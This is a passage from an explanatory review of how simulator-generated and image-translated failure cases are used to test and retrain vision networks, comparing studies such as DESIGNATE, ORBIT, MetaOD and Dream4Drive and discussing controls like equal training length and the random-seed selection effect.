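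The search uses a genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, which runs for 100 generations of 12 scenes each. One scene outranks another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. For example, a scene with an IoU of 0.2 and a diversity score of 0.05 outranks one with 0.6 and 0.06, but if their diversity scores were swapped, neither would outrank the other. The program mixes and slightly alters the settings of high-ranking scenes to create the next generation. When a new picture closely resembles one in the archive, it replaces the old one only if the network does worse on it.

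### When the picture does not match the map

Image translation can produce a picture that doesn't match its labels. If the label map contains a car but Pix2PixHD generates an empty road, DeepLabV3 will correctly find no car, and the program will record a complete failure.

To catch translation errors, Attaoui and colleagues also run DeepLabV3 on AirSim's raw rendering of the scene. They had noticed that the network usually does better on the translated image, as expected for a network trained on photographs. The program discards the scene if the network's IoU is more than 0.1 lower on the translated image than on the raw one. If a car's IoU drops from 0.75 in the raw rendering to 0 after translation, the translation has probably erased the car.

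The filter can miss scenes in which translation removes the car. If the car is so far away that the network's IoU is only 0.05 on the raw rendering, removing the car lowers the IoU by just 0.05, and the scene stays in the archive. Attaoui and colleagues report that Pix2PixHD tends to remove distant cars, because its training photographs contain none that cover so few pixels.

Their results suggest that this may have happened fairly often. In at least a quarter of the pictures that DESIGNATE collected, DeepLabV3 labeled no car pixels correctly. Under the filter's rule, the network can't have scored above 0.1 on the raw renderings of those scenes. Yet when Attaoui and colleagues ran the same search on raw renderings, looking for scenes where the network scored low, about 95% of the images scored 0.21 or more. The two results are hard to reconcile unless some pictures with missing cars passed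 the filter or the search on raw renderings worked poorly.

### Retraining on translated failures

The retraining results are more encouraging. Attaoui and colleagues added up to 900 images from each method to the 2,975 photographs in the Cityscapes training set, retrained DeepLabV3 for 100 epochs, and repeated the process ten times. They tested it on 500 real Cityscapes photographs outside the training set.

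They also ran the experiment on images of Mars, using a simulator they had built and 966 real test images from AI4MARS, a set of labelled photographs of the planet's surface. They describe the Mars task as object detection, but the network labels each pixel as rock, bedrock, sand or soil. The city scores below are the IoU for cars, and the Mars scores are the mean IoU over all categories.

| Images added to the real training set | City, median | City, mean | Mars, median | Mars, mean |
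|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no retraining | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| None, but 100 more epochs | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Real photographs with altered weather (TACTIC) | 0.84 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Random scenes, translated | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DESIGNATE's search, untranslated | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DESIGNATE's search without the diversity score, translated | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
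| DeepJanus, untranslated | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DeepJanus, translated | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DESIGNATE in full | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

DESIGNATE did best in both settings, and its city result was especially good on the hardest photographs. It raised the 5th percentile, the score that only the worst 5% of photographs fall below, from 0 to 0.34, while every other method left it at 0. DESIGNATE's searches produced only 721 city images on average, so its advantage didn't come from more data.

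The improvement over untranslated images is smaller when measured photograph by photograph. A randomly drawn score from the network retrained with DESIGNATE is higher than one from the network retrained with the version of DESIGNATE that doesn't translate images about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Attaoui and colleagues conclude that simulator images alone are less effective for retraining than translated ones. Their table supports this for DESIGNATE's own search, but not for DeepJanus, an older method that looks for pairs of similar images where the network succeeds on one and fails on the other. Translating DeepJanus's images lowered its city median from 0.87 to 0.86 and made no difference on Mars. Untranslated DeepJanus images also did better in the city than translated images that DESIGNATE found without its diversity score. The large gain appeared only when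 translation, failure search and the diversity score were combined, so the experiment does not show that realism is the main cause.

The Mars results more strongly support the worry about generator flaws. The Mars simulator is much cruder than AirSim, and searching its raw images produced the most severe failures, with a median IoU of 0.32, compared with 0.49 for the translated search. These failures were also the worst training data, and retraining on them lowered the network's mean IoU on real images from 0.49 to 0.47. Many of them were probably caused by the look of the simulated images, which a rover's camera would never produce.

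Pix2PixHD learned its style from the same Cityscapes photographs used to train the network under test, and the test photographs come from the same dataset. The translated images therefore resembled the test photographs in style. The network might not improve as much on photographs from another camera or continent.

### Searching without labels

DESIGNATE needs a simulator that can produce segmentation maps. Many can't, including PANGU, a detailed simulator of planetary surfaces that space companies use. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) introduced ORBIT, which adapts DESIGNATE to simulators without segmentation maps. They tested it only on the Mars segmentation network.

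ORBIT makes two changes. It replaces Pix2PixHD with CycleGAN, which translates the simulator's picture directly and can learn from two unrelated collections, one of simulated images and one of photographs. It also needs a failure score that works without the correct answer, and Attaoui and Pastore compare four:

- **Flipping:** the program mirrors the image and checks whether the network's labels are mirrored too.
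- **Noise:** the program adds slight noise and checks whether the labels change.
- **Surprise:** the program measures how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on the training images.
- **Uncertainty:** the program switches off random parts of the network several times and measures how much the labels vary.

For example, if the network labels a patch on the left of an image as rock, it should also label the matching patch on the right of the mirrored image as rock. If it doesn't, at least one of the two labels is wrong, though we don't know which.

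After retraining with ORBIT, the median IoU on real Mars photographs was 0.50 or 0.51 with CycleGAN's images and 0.49 or 0.50 with Pix2PixHD's, depending on the score. DESIGNATE reached 0.53 and random translated scenes 0.49, so ORBIT's advantage over random scenes is small at the median. The advantage is larger for the hardest photographs, as the 5th-percentile IoU was between 0.19 and 0.22 for the ORBIT versions and 0.11 for random scenes.

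An engineer has to label ORBIT's images by hand before retraining, which removes one of the main advantages of using a simulator. CycleGAN's images also match the simulated scene less closely. Attaoui and Pastore warn that the search might turn the rover so that a small rock comes into view, but the translated image might leave the rock out.

Their comparison of the two translation networks gives some evidence that the search does not depend on one generator's flaws. They grouped the scenes found with the two networks by content, and nearly every group contained scenes from both. With the surprise score, for example, only three of 34 groups came from a single network. The searches found failures in much the same kinds of scene with either network, although in different proportions for two of the four scores. However, both networks learned from the same Mars photographs and worked with the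 same simulator, so they could share flaws.

### Evidence from detectors

Two studies of detectors show how much the look of a simulator can matter, although neither searched for failures. Tan, B N and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, trained a detector for event cameras, which report only the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than a set amount. The CARLA simulator imitates this by comparing successive rendered frames, whereas a real sensor reacts within microseconds and produces its own noise.

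The detector trained only on events from CARLA reached an mAP of 4.26 on a test set with day and night scenes. A version trained on recordings of the same total length, mostly from a real event camera, reached 15.69. The paper describes the test set as entirely real in one place and about half real in another. If half of it did come from CARLA, the first detector's score is even more disappointing, because it was trained on the same simulator. Either way, the result comes from an unusual sensor and is weak evidence of how well ordinary rendered images would work.

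For ordinary cameras, the best evidence for translation comes from *NeuralSRender* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a video diffusion model to turn simulated driving videos into realistic ones. For every pixel, the simulator supplies the depth, the direction the surface faces, its base colour, and how metallic and rough it is. A text prompt sets the weather and time of day.

The model trains first on synthetic videos, for which these properties are exact, and then on real videos, from which it learns a realistic appearance. Another network has to estimate the properties of the real videos. During this second stage, Lu and colleagues freeze the part of the model that takes the properties as input, so that errors in the estimates don't undo what it has learned about geometry.

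They trained YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on several versions of the same CARLA scenes and tested it on nuImages, a set of real driving photographs. They also trained a segmentation network and tested it on Cityscapes. They used no real images for either network during this training. AP50 is AP with a minimum IoU of 0.5. Depth error measures how much the translated video's geometry differs from the original's.

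| Version of the CARLA scenes | Detection, AP50 | Segmentation, mean IoU | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw renderings | 35.1 | 32.4 | – |
| Translated from depth only | 30.9 | 37.4 | 0.060 |
| Translated from edges only | 37.4 | 35.2 | 0.040 |
| Translated from base colour only | 38.1 | 37.6 | 0.041 |
| Translated from all five properties | 40.6 | 40.8 | 0.032 |

Full translation raised AP50 by 5.5 points with no new scenes or labels, so the gain must come from how the scenes look. This is direct evidence that CARLA's appearance makes a detector perform worse on real photographs.

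The version translated from depth alone improved segmentation by 5 points but made detection 4.2 points worse than raw renderings did. A translation method that helps a segmentation network can therefore harm a detector, which is a reason for caution about the DESIGNATE results. Distorted geometry may explain the worse detection, since depth errors were largest in this version and smallest in the full version. If a translated car has shifted or changed shape, the simulator's box no longer fits it. Four translated versions are too few to establish this pattern.

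Lu and colleagues used ordinary traffic. Nobody can tell from their experiment whether translated failures would help a detector more than translated ordinary scenes.

### Realistic is not the same as useful

Translation also introduces errors, some of them worse for training than a crude texture. One version of NeuralSRender rendered the rear of a car as its front and distorted the road markings. The car's bounding box would still fit, so this reversal might do little harm to a detector that only has to find vehicles. A competing edge-based method added objects not in the scene. The simulator has no labels for these, so training would penalise a detector for finding them.

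Missing objects cause the opposite error. When TACTIC, the weather-changing method in the DESIGNATE comparison, turned street photographs into rain or daytime snow scenes, the cars disappeared from some images but their labels remained. A detector that trains on such images learns to report cars on empty roads. The risk is greatest for small, distant or partly hidden cars, which are also the ones a failure search is most likely to select.

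Better-looking synthetic images also don't necessarily make better training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate training images for 200 object categories. They trained a classifier on each model's images and tested it on real photographs. When the prompt was just the category name, classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to perform worse, even though those images looked better and followed the prompts more closely.

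To find out why, they trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep an object's shape but remove its texture, and others on 9-by-9-pixel patches, which show texture but almost no shape. The gap between synthetic and real training data was much narrower with depth maps. Fine detail suffered more than coarse detail. The newer models also produced a narrower range of images, concentrated on attractive ones.

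These were classifiers, and the generators worked from text instead of a simulated scene. A simulator fixes the layout of a translated image, which should preserve more variety. But the finding about texture still matters for translation, because a network can pick up artificial texture in an image that a person might accept as a photograph. In the example of the 1,000 rendered overlaps, that texture would mark the failure class just as well as a crude rendering.

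### Randomizing the look, or rendering easy scenes too

Domain randomization varies textures and lighting at random instead of aiming for realism, so that no single texture or kind of light is associated with the failure. Khirodkar and Kitani's results on real surveillance video show that what a detector learns from such images can transfer to real ones.

However, all of their training images were synthetic. When only the failures are rendered, randomization removes clues that differ between renders but not those that all renders share. If every rendered edge is slightly too sharp, sharp edges still predict a hidden car.

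Rendering easy scenes as well as failures addresses this more directly. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example adds 1,000 renders without overlapping cars to the 1,000 with them. A detector that predicts a hidden car in every render would then be wrong half the time, so training would discourage it. The renderer's look would still help predict an overlap, because half of the renders show one but only 2% of the photographs do. To remove that difference, the engineer would need 49,000 easy renders for the 1,000 overlaps. Overlaps would then make up 2% of the whole training set again, so the set would no longer target the failure.

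A more efficient design is to render each failing scene twice, once as it is and once without the farther car. The two images share their textures, light and background, so only the visible part of the farther car explains the extra box in the first. This takes one more rendering per scene, and the simulator can label both images correctly. The pairing is a proposal from first principles and would still need testing on photographs.

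The two-car experiment of Fremont and colleagues used the same tools to generate ordinary scenes and scenes with overlapping cars. The detector saw no photographs, so it can't have improved by learning to tell rendered images from photographs. But it may have learned how overlapping cars look in GTA V rather than how they look on a road.

### The cross-renderer test

A second renderer can help show whether the detector has learned the failure or the look of the renderer. An engineer finds failures in renderer A, retrains the detector on them, and then builds new scenes of the same failure class in renderer B, which has its own car models, textures and lighting. The engineer then tests the original and retrained detectors in both renderers. Scenic makes the scenes for renderer B easier to build, because it works with both GTA V and CARLA and much of a program can stay the same.

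Suppose retraining on failing scenes from renderer A raises recall on overlapping cars from 60% to 80% in A. If recall also rises from 58% to 75% in renderer B, the detector has learned something about overlapping cars that does not depend on A's artifacts. If it rises only from 58% to 59% in B, most of the gain depends on how A renders scenes. To test whether targeting failures helped, the engineer also needs a third detector, retrained on the same number of ordinary scenes from A.

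Before retraining, the engineer can run a simpler check by rebuilding each counterexample in renderer B and running the original detector on it. If the detector fails in both renderers, the content of the scene probably caused the failure, and the image is worth adding to the training set. If it fails only in A, the cause may be a flaw in A's textures or 3D models. Jain and colleagues ran a similar check by testing their counterexamples on YOLOv3, using a second detector instead of a second renderer.

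CARLA and AirSim both use the Unreal Engine, so a detector retrained on scenes from one and tested on scenes from the other could pass by relying on an artifact they share. Pairing either simulator with a renderer that pastes photographs of cars onto photographs of roads would make a better test.

Dreossi and colleagues, Fremont and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues all tested their retrained detectors on images from the generator that had supplied the failures, so none of them ran the cross-renderer test. Attaoui and Pastore came closest by swapping translation networks and comparing the failures found with each and the results of retraining on them. However, they did not retrain a network on one translator's images and test it on the other's, and their network did segmentation.

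Real photographs of the failure class would be a stricter test than any second renderer. DESIGNATE used real test photographs, but they showed city streets in general. The lowest scores rose, which suggests that the network improved on difficult scenes, but these may not have been the kinds of scene that the search had found.

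## Whether ordinary data or longer training would do as well

If a detector improves after engineers add failing scenes to its training set, the failures may not be the reason. Adding images usually also makes the training set larger, introduces scenes the detector has never seen, and lengthens training. Any of these changes could raise the detector's scores without a search for failures.

In the 2018 experiment, the retrained detectors had more images, more training and new scenes. Dreossi and colleagues trained every detector for 65 epochs, so the original detector processed 97,500 images (1,500 × 65) and each retrained one processed 146,250 (2,250 × 65). Almost any random scene would also have been new, because the original training set covered so few of the generator's combinations. A sceptic would therefore predict that adding 750 random scenes would have produced much of the same gain.

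The usual reply is that random scenes teach an accurate detector little, because an image it already handles well produces a small loss and hardly changes its weights. This is plausible for the 2018 detector, which had precision and recall above 98% on random scenes. It is much less plausible for the detector in the overlapping-cars experiment, which found only 37% of the cars in ordinary images from Driving in the Matrix and so could have learned something from almost any new image.

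### Controls for a fair comparison

Four controls separate targeting from the other explanations. The last three columns show which of them the founding experiments had.

| Control | What it rules out | 2018 study | Overlapping cars, Matrix images | Overlapping cars, two-car images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal set size | A larger training set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal training steps | Longer training | No | Yes, at equal epochs | Yes, at equal epochs |
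| Equal number of ordinary new scenes | New or more varied scenes | No | No | Yes |
| Several training runs | Chance | Five | Eight | Eight |

To match the number of training steps, a detector with a training set of 2,250 images would have to stop after about 43 epochs, when it had processed 97,500 images. It would then see each original image 43 times instead of 65, which alone might make it do worse on ordinary scenes. Training another detector with 750 ordinary new scenes avoids this problem, because the two detectors then have the same set size, number of steps and exposure to the original images.

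The number of runs determines how small a gain an experiment can detect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two averages of *n* runs has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). If *s* is 2 points and *n* is 5, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be chance. Engineers should also generate new images for some of the runs, to see how much the results depend on the particular images. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* used three training runs but only one pool of generated images per condition, and notes that it therefore couldn't measure that dependence. Across its six datasets, adding generated images did not consistently improve detection.

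The 2018 study is also unclear about whether its ordinary augmentation replaced the original images with altered ones or added the altered images to the originals. If it replaced the originals, the detectors trained on counterexamples also had 50% more training than the detector trained with ordinary augmentation, which they outperformed.

Fremont and colleagues kept the set size fixed because they thought that training on synthetic images took more resources than producing them. Their two-car experiment also compares targeted scenes with ordinary ones, although they did not present it that way. They replaced up to 300 ordinary images with targeted ones made with the same tools, so the first detector had trained on ordinary scenes where the retrained detector had targeted ones. The 8-point gain in recall is the best evidence in the founding work that targeted data works better than ordinary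 data, at least on synthetic images of the targeted class.

### Images that caused errors against images that did not have to

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, compared error-causing images with unselected ones and tested the detector on real photographs. Their system, MetaOD, makes images without a simulator by pasting an extra object onto a photograph where it covers nothing already there. It then runs the detector on both versions, which should produce the same boxes except for the pasted object's. If the detector stops detecting a cyclist after MetaOD pastes a car elsewhere in the street, the new image counts as error-causing.

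Wang and Su trained a small detector, SSD MobileNet, on 900 street photographs for 200,000 steps. MetaOD then made 18,707 images from those photographs that caused errors. Training resumed for another 10,000 steps with one of three training sets:

| Training images | mAP |
|---|---|
| The 900 photographs | 9.3 |
| The photographs plus 900 images that caused errors | 10.5 |
| The photographs plus 900 unselected MetaOD images | 8.6 |

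The last two versions had the same set size and number of training steps, so neither explains the 1.9-point gap between them. Extra training on the old photographs also helped less than training on the error-causing images. These results appear to be direct evidence against the sceptic's view that ordinary data or longer training would do as well.

But the test set had only 100 photographs, and the paper reports one run for each version. The mAP averages ten categories, so if one category had only five objects in the test set, finding one more of them could raise its AP by up to 20 points and the mAP by up to 2, which is more than the gap.

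The labels are also wrong, because MetaOD reuses the original photograph's labels and leaves the pasted object unlabelled. Training then penalises the detector for finding that object, which may be why the unselected images lowered the score. Both sets of images have this flaw, but a comparison with correctly labelled random images might have given a different result.

The detector had also been trained for unusually long. With 48 images per step, 200,000 steps amount to more than 10,000 passes over the same 900 photographs, so it had probably memorised many of them. The result does not settle the question, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with a better detector and a larger test set.

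### Giving the real images more training

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of training time in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*. They studied systems that generate driving videos to train three-dimensional detectors, which use several cameras to estimate each object's position and size. Earlier studies typically trained a detector on synthetic data and then on real data, for twice as many epochs in total as the detector trained only on real data.

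With the standard number of epochs, a detector trained only on real data scored 34.5 mAP on nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. Two earlier systems, Panacea and SubjectDrive, scored 37.1 and 38.1, apparent gains of 2.6 and 3.6 points, but they used twice as many epochs. When Zeng and colleagues also doubled the epochs for training on real data alone, the detector scored 38.4, higher than both.

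The paper lists even lower scores for several other systems, but some of those comparisons look unreliable. DriveDreamer, for example, has a higher mAP than the standard real-data detector but a much lower NDS (39.5 against 46.9), which is the benchmark's combined score. That suggests a different detector produced its figures.

Zeng and colleagues' own system, Dream4Drive, inserts 3D models of cars, cones and other objects into real videos. A generative network then redraws each video with matching shadows and reflections. They made 420 samples this way, about 1.5% as many as the real ones. The table gives mAP at their higher image resolution. In the "pasted" version, they inserted the same models without redrawing the scene.

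| Training length | Real only | Real plus pasted objects | Real plus Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

Dream4Drive added 4.6 points at the standard training length, but doubling the training on real images added 6.1. With longer training, Dream4Drive's advantage fell to 1.4 points, and the advantage of pasted objects disappeared. Testing only at the standard length would have greatly overestimated both advantages.

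The remaining 1.4-point gain is probably not due to chance, since mAP changed by at most 0.2 points when Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random selections of scenes. But at the lower resolution, the gain with double-length training was only 0.3 points. With 35 scenes instead of seven, the gain at double length was only 0.1 points, with an mAP of 42.3 against 42.2 for real data alone.

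Dream4Drive chose its scenes at random from those with room for another object, without checking whether the detector failed on them. Its gain supports the sceptic's view that varied new data can help without a search for failures. However, adding distant objects produced a higher mAP than adding close ones (40.5 against 39.7), which Zeng and colleagues attribute partly to detectors' difficulty with distant objects. This is some evidence that targeting a detector's weaknesses helps.

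*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* added generated copies of real scenes to the real images and also limited training time, halving the number of epochs to compensate for the larger set. Ordinary variation again helped without any targeting, raising the mAP of a three-dimensional detector from 37.59 to 38.60 even though the copies showed essentially the same scenes.

### Failing attributes against whole classes

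In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared equal numbers of targeted and general synthetic images, but for classification rather than detection. One baseline gave a text-to-image model only the name of a class, such as "desk". Another also described attributes linked to the classifier's errors, such as a pink colour or a fabric texture. They tested three kinds of network on two sets of real photographs, one for recognising whether a person was wearing lipstick and the other for telling ten kinds of object apart.

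The two baselines can be compared in 18 cases, with three different numbers of added images for each network and task. The attribute prompts did better in 15 of these and scored 0.4 points higher on average across all 18. The differences ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.95. The paper gives one score for each network, so many of the smaller differences could be chance, but the results overall favour targeting.

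SafeFix itself works differently. It edits real training photographs to give them the failing attributes, and a second model discards edits that went wrong. For one network on the lipstick task, with 1,000 added images, accuracy was:

| Added images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.68 |
| Class prompts | 90.87 |
| Attribute prompts | 90.93 |
| SafeFix | 91.69 |

Naming the failing attributes in the prompts added only 0.06 points over class prompts, while SafeFix's editing and filtering added another 0.76, so in this case how Xu and colleagues made the images mattered much more than which weakness they targeted.

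Another of their experiments separates rare attributes from failing ones. For a network called CLIP, yellow hair was rare and caused errors, while red hair was also rare but did not cause errors. Adding images of people with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points. Adding images of people with red hair lowered accuracy on that group by 0.81 points, or about five of 621 photographs. Both additions raised overall accuracy by similar amounts, so someone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the diagnosis made no difference.

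The gain for yellow hair is probably exaggerated, because Xu and colleagues used the same photographs to find the weakness and to measure the improvement. A group chosen for its low score is likely to score somewhat higher after any retraining.

### Aiming against concentrating

Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, ran a more tightly controlled test on segmentation of camouflaged animals. They sorted unlabelled real photographs into 75 groups and estimated how uncertain the network was about each group. They then added 1,000 generated images to the training set, choosing more that resembled the high-uncertainty groups, and compared this with adding 1,000 generated images chosen at random.

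Over eight training runs per method, targeting raised the score on real photographs by 0.0024, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the networks scored about 0.70. This difference was well within the variation between runs. Because uncertainty may have been a poor guide to failure, Dobhal and Singh also allocated images by the network's true error on the test set, which no engineer would know in practice. The gain over three runs was 0.0008. Training for about a third longer, so that the extra images no longer displaced the original ones, did not help either.

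Dobhal and Singh also added a control that the other studies lack. A targeted training set differs from a random one in two ways, because it favors difficult images and concentrates on a few kinds of image. To separate these effects, they kept the same uneven allocation but gave the most images to the groups the network was *least* uncertain about. Networks trained this way had the highest average score for both network designs on both test sets, although the differences were again within the noise.

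The result does not transfer directly to a failure search. Dobhal and Singh's generated images resembled photographs that were difficult for the network, but nobody checked whether the network failed on the generated images, as a simulator search does. Their control would still be useful for detectors. In the two-car experiment, for instance, engineers could also replace 300 scenes with scenes from an equally narrow but easy class, such as two cars far apart.

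### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the test sets. Suppose overlapping cars make up 2% of the cars in a test set, and targeted retraining raises recall on them from 60% to 80%. Overall recall then rises by only 0.4 points, which an experiment could easily miss. Longer training that raises recall by 1 point in every category would look better, even though it helps much less with overlapping cars.

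Targeting failing scenes clearly helped with overlapping cars. Simple-PAT had a much lower worst-case error than uniform training but did worse on typical scenes. Most of TaxiNet's improvement came from broad sampling when the test covered the aircraft's whole range of starting positions. An engineer who wants a better average score should therefore try longer training and ordinary new scenes first, but these are less likely to be enough for a rare class where failures are serious.

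Targeting difficult cases can also raise the overall score if those cases are common in the test images, as small, distant cars probably were in Khirodkar and Kitani's surveillance video.

*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) also supports targeting a detector's weaknesses. Panev, Jeon and colleagues used 5,453 generated aerial images to find the kinds of scene where vehicle detectors did worst. Urban and industrial areas were among the recurring weaknesses. They then added small sets of real photographs of those scenes, about 2,000 for each kind, and AP rose by up to 13% with far fewer added images than untargeted augmentation needed. Because the added images were photographs, the detector could not have improved by learning a generator's artifacts. But someone had to collect and label them, so the result supports targeted data collection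 rather than retraining on simulated failures.

### The price of a failure

Random scenes need no search, which can save a lot of time. At the rate uniform sampling found failures in the 2018 study, collecting 750 failures would take about 73,000 scenes and more than six hours. Generating 750 random scenes at the same speed would take about four minutes.

The simulator also labels the 72,000 or so scenes that the search discards, so a detector could be trained on all 73,000, including the same 750 failures. Running 65 epochs on that set would take about 33 times as much training as on the 2,250 images. A search is worthwhile when training is slow compared with rendering and checking scenes, which is the situation Fremont and colleagues describe. It makes much less sense when rendering is the slow part, because it discards 99% of the rendered images.

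Each round of search and retraining also takes longer as the detector improves. In Dreossi and colleagues' experiment, the first three rounds took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. Random scenes become less useful too, because the detector fails on fewer of them after each round.

Choosing scenes takes time even without looking for failures. To make Dream4Drive's 420 samples, Zeng and colleagues had a language model check 700 videos for room to insert an object, which took nearly two hours. Generating the new videos took about 47 minutes, and the whole process required only five minutes of human work.

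## Whether retraining fixes the class or only the scenes added

A detector that improves after training on failing scenes may have learned to handle a whole kind of scene, or only the particular cars and roads engineers added. Only the choice of test images can distinguish these cases. A higher score on held-out failures is weaker evidence of the broader improvement than it seems.

### Four levels of success

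Suppose a detector misses a white van partly hidden behind a red hatchback on a forest road, and engineers retrain it on a few hundred such images. They could then test it at four levels:

| Level | Test images | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Added images | The failing images used for retraining | The same pictures of the van |
| Same objects | New scenes with objects and backgrounds from the training images | The van and the hatchback on the forest road, in new positions and light |
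| Same failure class | New scenes of the class, with objects or backgrounds the detector has never seen | A grey pickup behind a bus in a city |
| Whole parameter range | Any scene the generator can produce | Single cars, distant cars, cars in tunnels |

A detector can do well on the added images by memorising them. Engineers who say they have fixed a failure usually mean the whole class of failures, so they need to test the detector on scenes with new objects or backgrounds.

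A good average over the whole range can't replace that test, because a rare class hardly affects the average. The strictest test of the whole range is to search for the worst case, as Nugent and Deng did with their networks.

The original experiments mostly tested retrained detectors on new scenes with the same objects. Dreossi and colleagues built their failure test sets from the same 36 car models and 35 backgrounds as their training images. Fremont and colleagues used the same 13 car models in their added images and their test images of overlapping cars, and they tested the close-car scenario only on ordinary scenes. Neither group held back a car model to test whether retraining also helped with it.

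### Failures that depend on the random seed

Two detectors trained on the same images will differ because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, both of which are set by a number called the seed. A search collects the scenes on which one detector fails, and some of those failures come from its seed. Almost any newly trained detector will pass many of the scenes it failed because of its seed, whatever images the new detector is trained on, and this is called the selection effect.

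In a hypothetical example, a generator produces 10,000 scenes. Sixty show something that detectors can't learn from the training images, so every detector trained on those images fails on all 60. Another 4,000 are borderline, and each detector fails on a random 1% of these. The first detector therefore fails on 60 + 40 = 100 scenes, which the engineers keep as a failure test set.

They then train a second detector on the old images with a new seed. It fails on the same 60 scenes but passes nearly all of the other 40. It scores 40% on the failure test set, compared with 0% for the first detector, so retraining on the old data alone appears to have fixed 40 failures. But the second detector also fails on about 40 other borderline scenes, so it is no better than the first over all 10,000 scenes.

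Now suppose a detector retrained with counterexamples passes 55 of the 100. The counterexamples deserve credit for about 15 of these, not 55.

The control is a detector retrained from scratch on the old images, with a new seed and the same number of training steps. Engineers should test it on the same failures, preferably with several seeds, and credit the added scenes only with improvement beyond the control's score. This control requires extra training time but no new images. Comparing against a detector trained with ordinary new scenes also removes the selection effect, which arises because the test scenes were chosen for the original detector's failures, since that detector is newly trained too. Testing on fresh scenes from the failure class also avoids the effect.

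The best measurement of the effect comes from a language task. For *Beat the AI* (2020), people wrote questions about short passages, and the researchers kept only those that a given model got wrong. They retrained each model ten times on its original data with new random seeds, and also trained versions on a standard set of about 88,000 questions plus 10,000 that the model had failed. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on 1,000 held-out questions that each original model had failed.

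| Model | Original | Old data, new seeds | With 10,000 failed questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0 | 16.1 | 34.7 |

For RoBERTa, nearly half of the apparent gain would have come from retraining on the old data. For BiDAF, an older and weaker model, the share was about 80%. A third model, BERT, reached 43.7% with the added questions. The paper gives two figures for BERT without them, 18.9% and 24.4%, so the exact share is unclear, but the gain was large by either figure. Training on failures can therefore improve some models, though not all, even after allowing for the selection effect.

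A small gain can also disappear under new seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model's error appeared to fall from 4.9% to 3.5% as its training set grew. When the researchers repeated the training with three new seeds, the error stayed at about 4% at every size. The sets of items that two runs got wrong at the same training-set size had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.60. If the two runs made equal numbers of errors, about three quarters of one run's errors recurred in the other.

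These figures don't transfer directly to object detectors, and Dreossi and colleagues report no detector retrained on the old images alone. Their comparison with ordinary augmentation gives a rough idea of the selection effect's size. They also trained a new detector with cropped, flipped and blurred images, and it gained only about a third as much precision as the detectors trained with counterexamples. Unless those alterations made the detector worse, the selection effect can't explain most of the gain from counterexamples, though the extra data and training still might.

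### Three rounds of search and retraining

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the cycle of search and retraining to see whether the detector would overfit to the counterexamples, and whether the search would eventually find no more of them.

In each round, they used uniform sampling to collect counterexamples to the best detector so far. Half became a failure test set. They added images from the other half to the training set, in amounts equal to 8, 17, 35 or 50% of its size, and trained a detector on each of the four enlarged sets. In the first round, they added between 120 and 750 images to the original 1,500. The best of the four detectors went on to the next round, and its training set kept all the images from earlier rounds.

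Each cell below gives precision, then recall, in per cent. Bold type marks the detectors that the second and third searches used.

| Detector | Original test set | First-round failures | Second-round failures | Third-round failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | | |
| Round 1, 8% added | 98.4 / 98.6 | 76.3 / 87.1 | | |
| **Round 1, 17% added** | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | |
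| Round 1, 35% added | 98.4 / 99.1 | 82.3 / 91.1 | | |
| Round 1, 50% added | 98.7 / 99.1 | 80.0 / 91.5 | | |
| Round 2, 8% added | 99.5 / 99.6 | 72.9 / 86.9 | 71.6 / 86.1 | |
| Round 2, 17% added | 99.5 / 99.5 | 74.2 / 84.2 | 72.9 / 86.3 | |
| Round 2, 35% added | 99.3 / 99.6 | 77.3 / 87.2 | 75.7 / 87.6 | |
| **Round 2, 50% added** | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| Round 3, 8% added | 98.9 / 99.7 | 71.1 / 85.7 | 77.3 / 89.9 | 75.8 / 88.6 |
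| Round 3, 17% added | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |
| Round 3, 35% added | 98.3 / 99.4 | 72.7 / 80.6 | 80.9 / 88.2 | 77.0 / 84.8 |
| Round 3, 50% added | 99.1 / 99.6 | 75.1 / 88.1 | 78.9 / 95.7 | 79.0 / 91.7 |

The search for failures took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second, 26 in the third and more than 50 in the fourth, which was unfinished. Dreossi and colleagues interpret the rising search times as a sign that failures become harder to find, and call this an "informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance".

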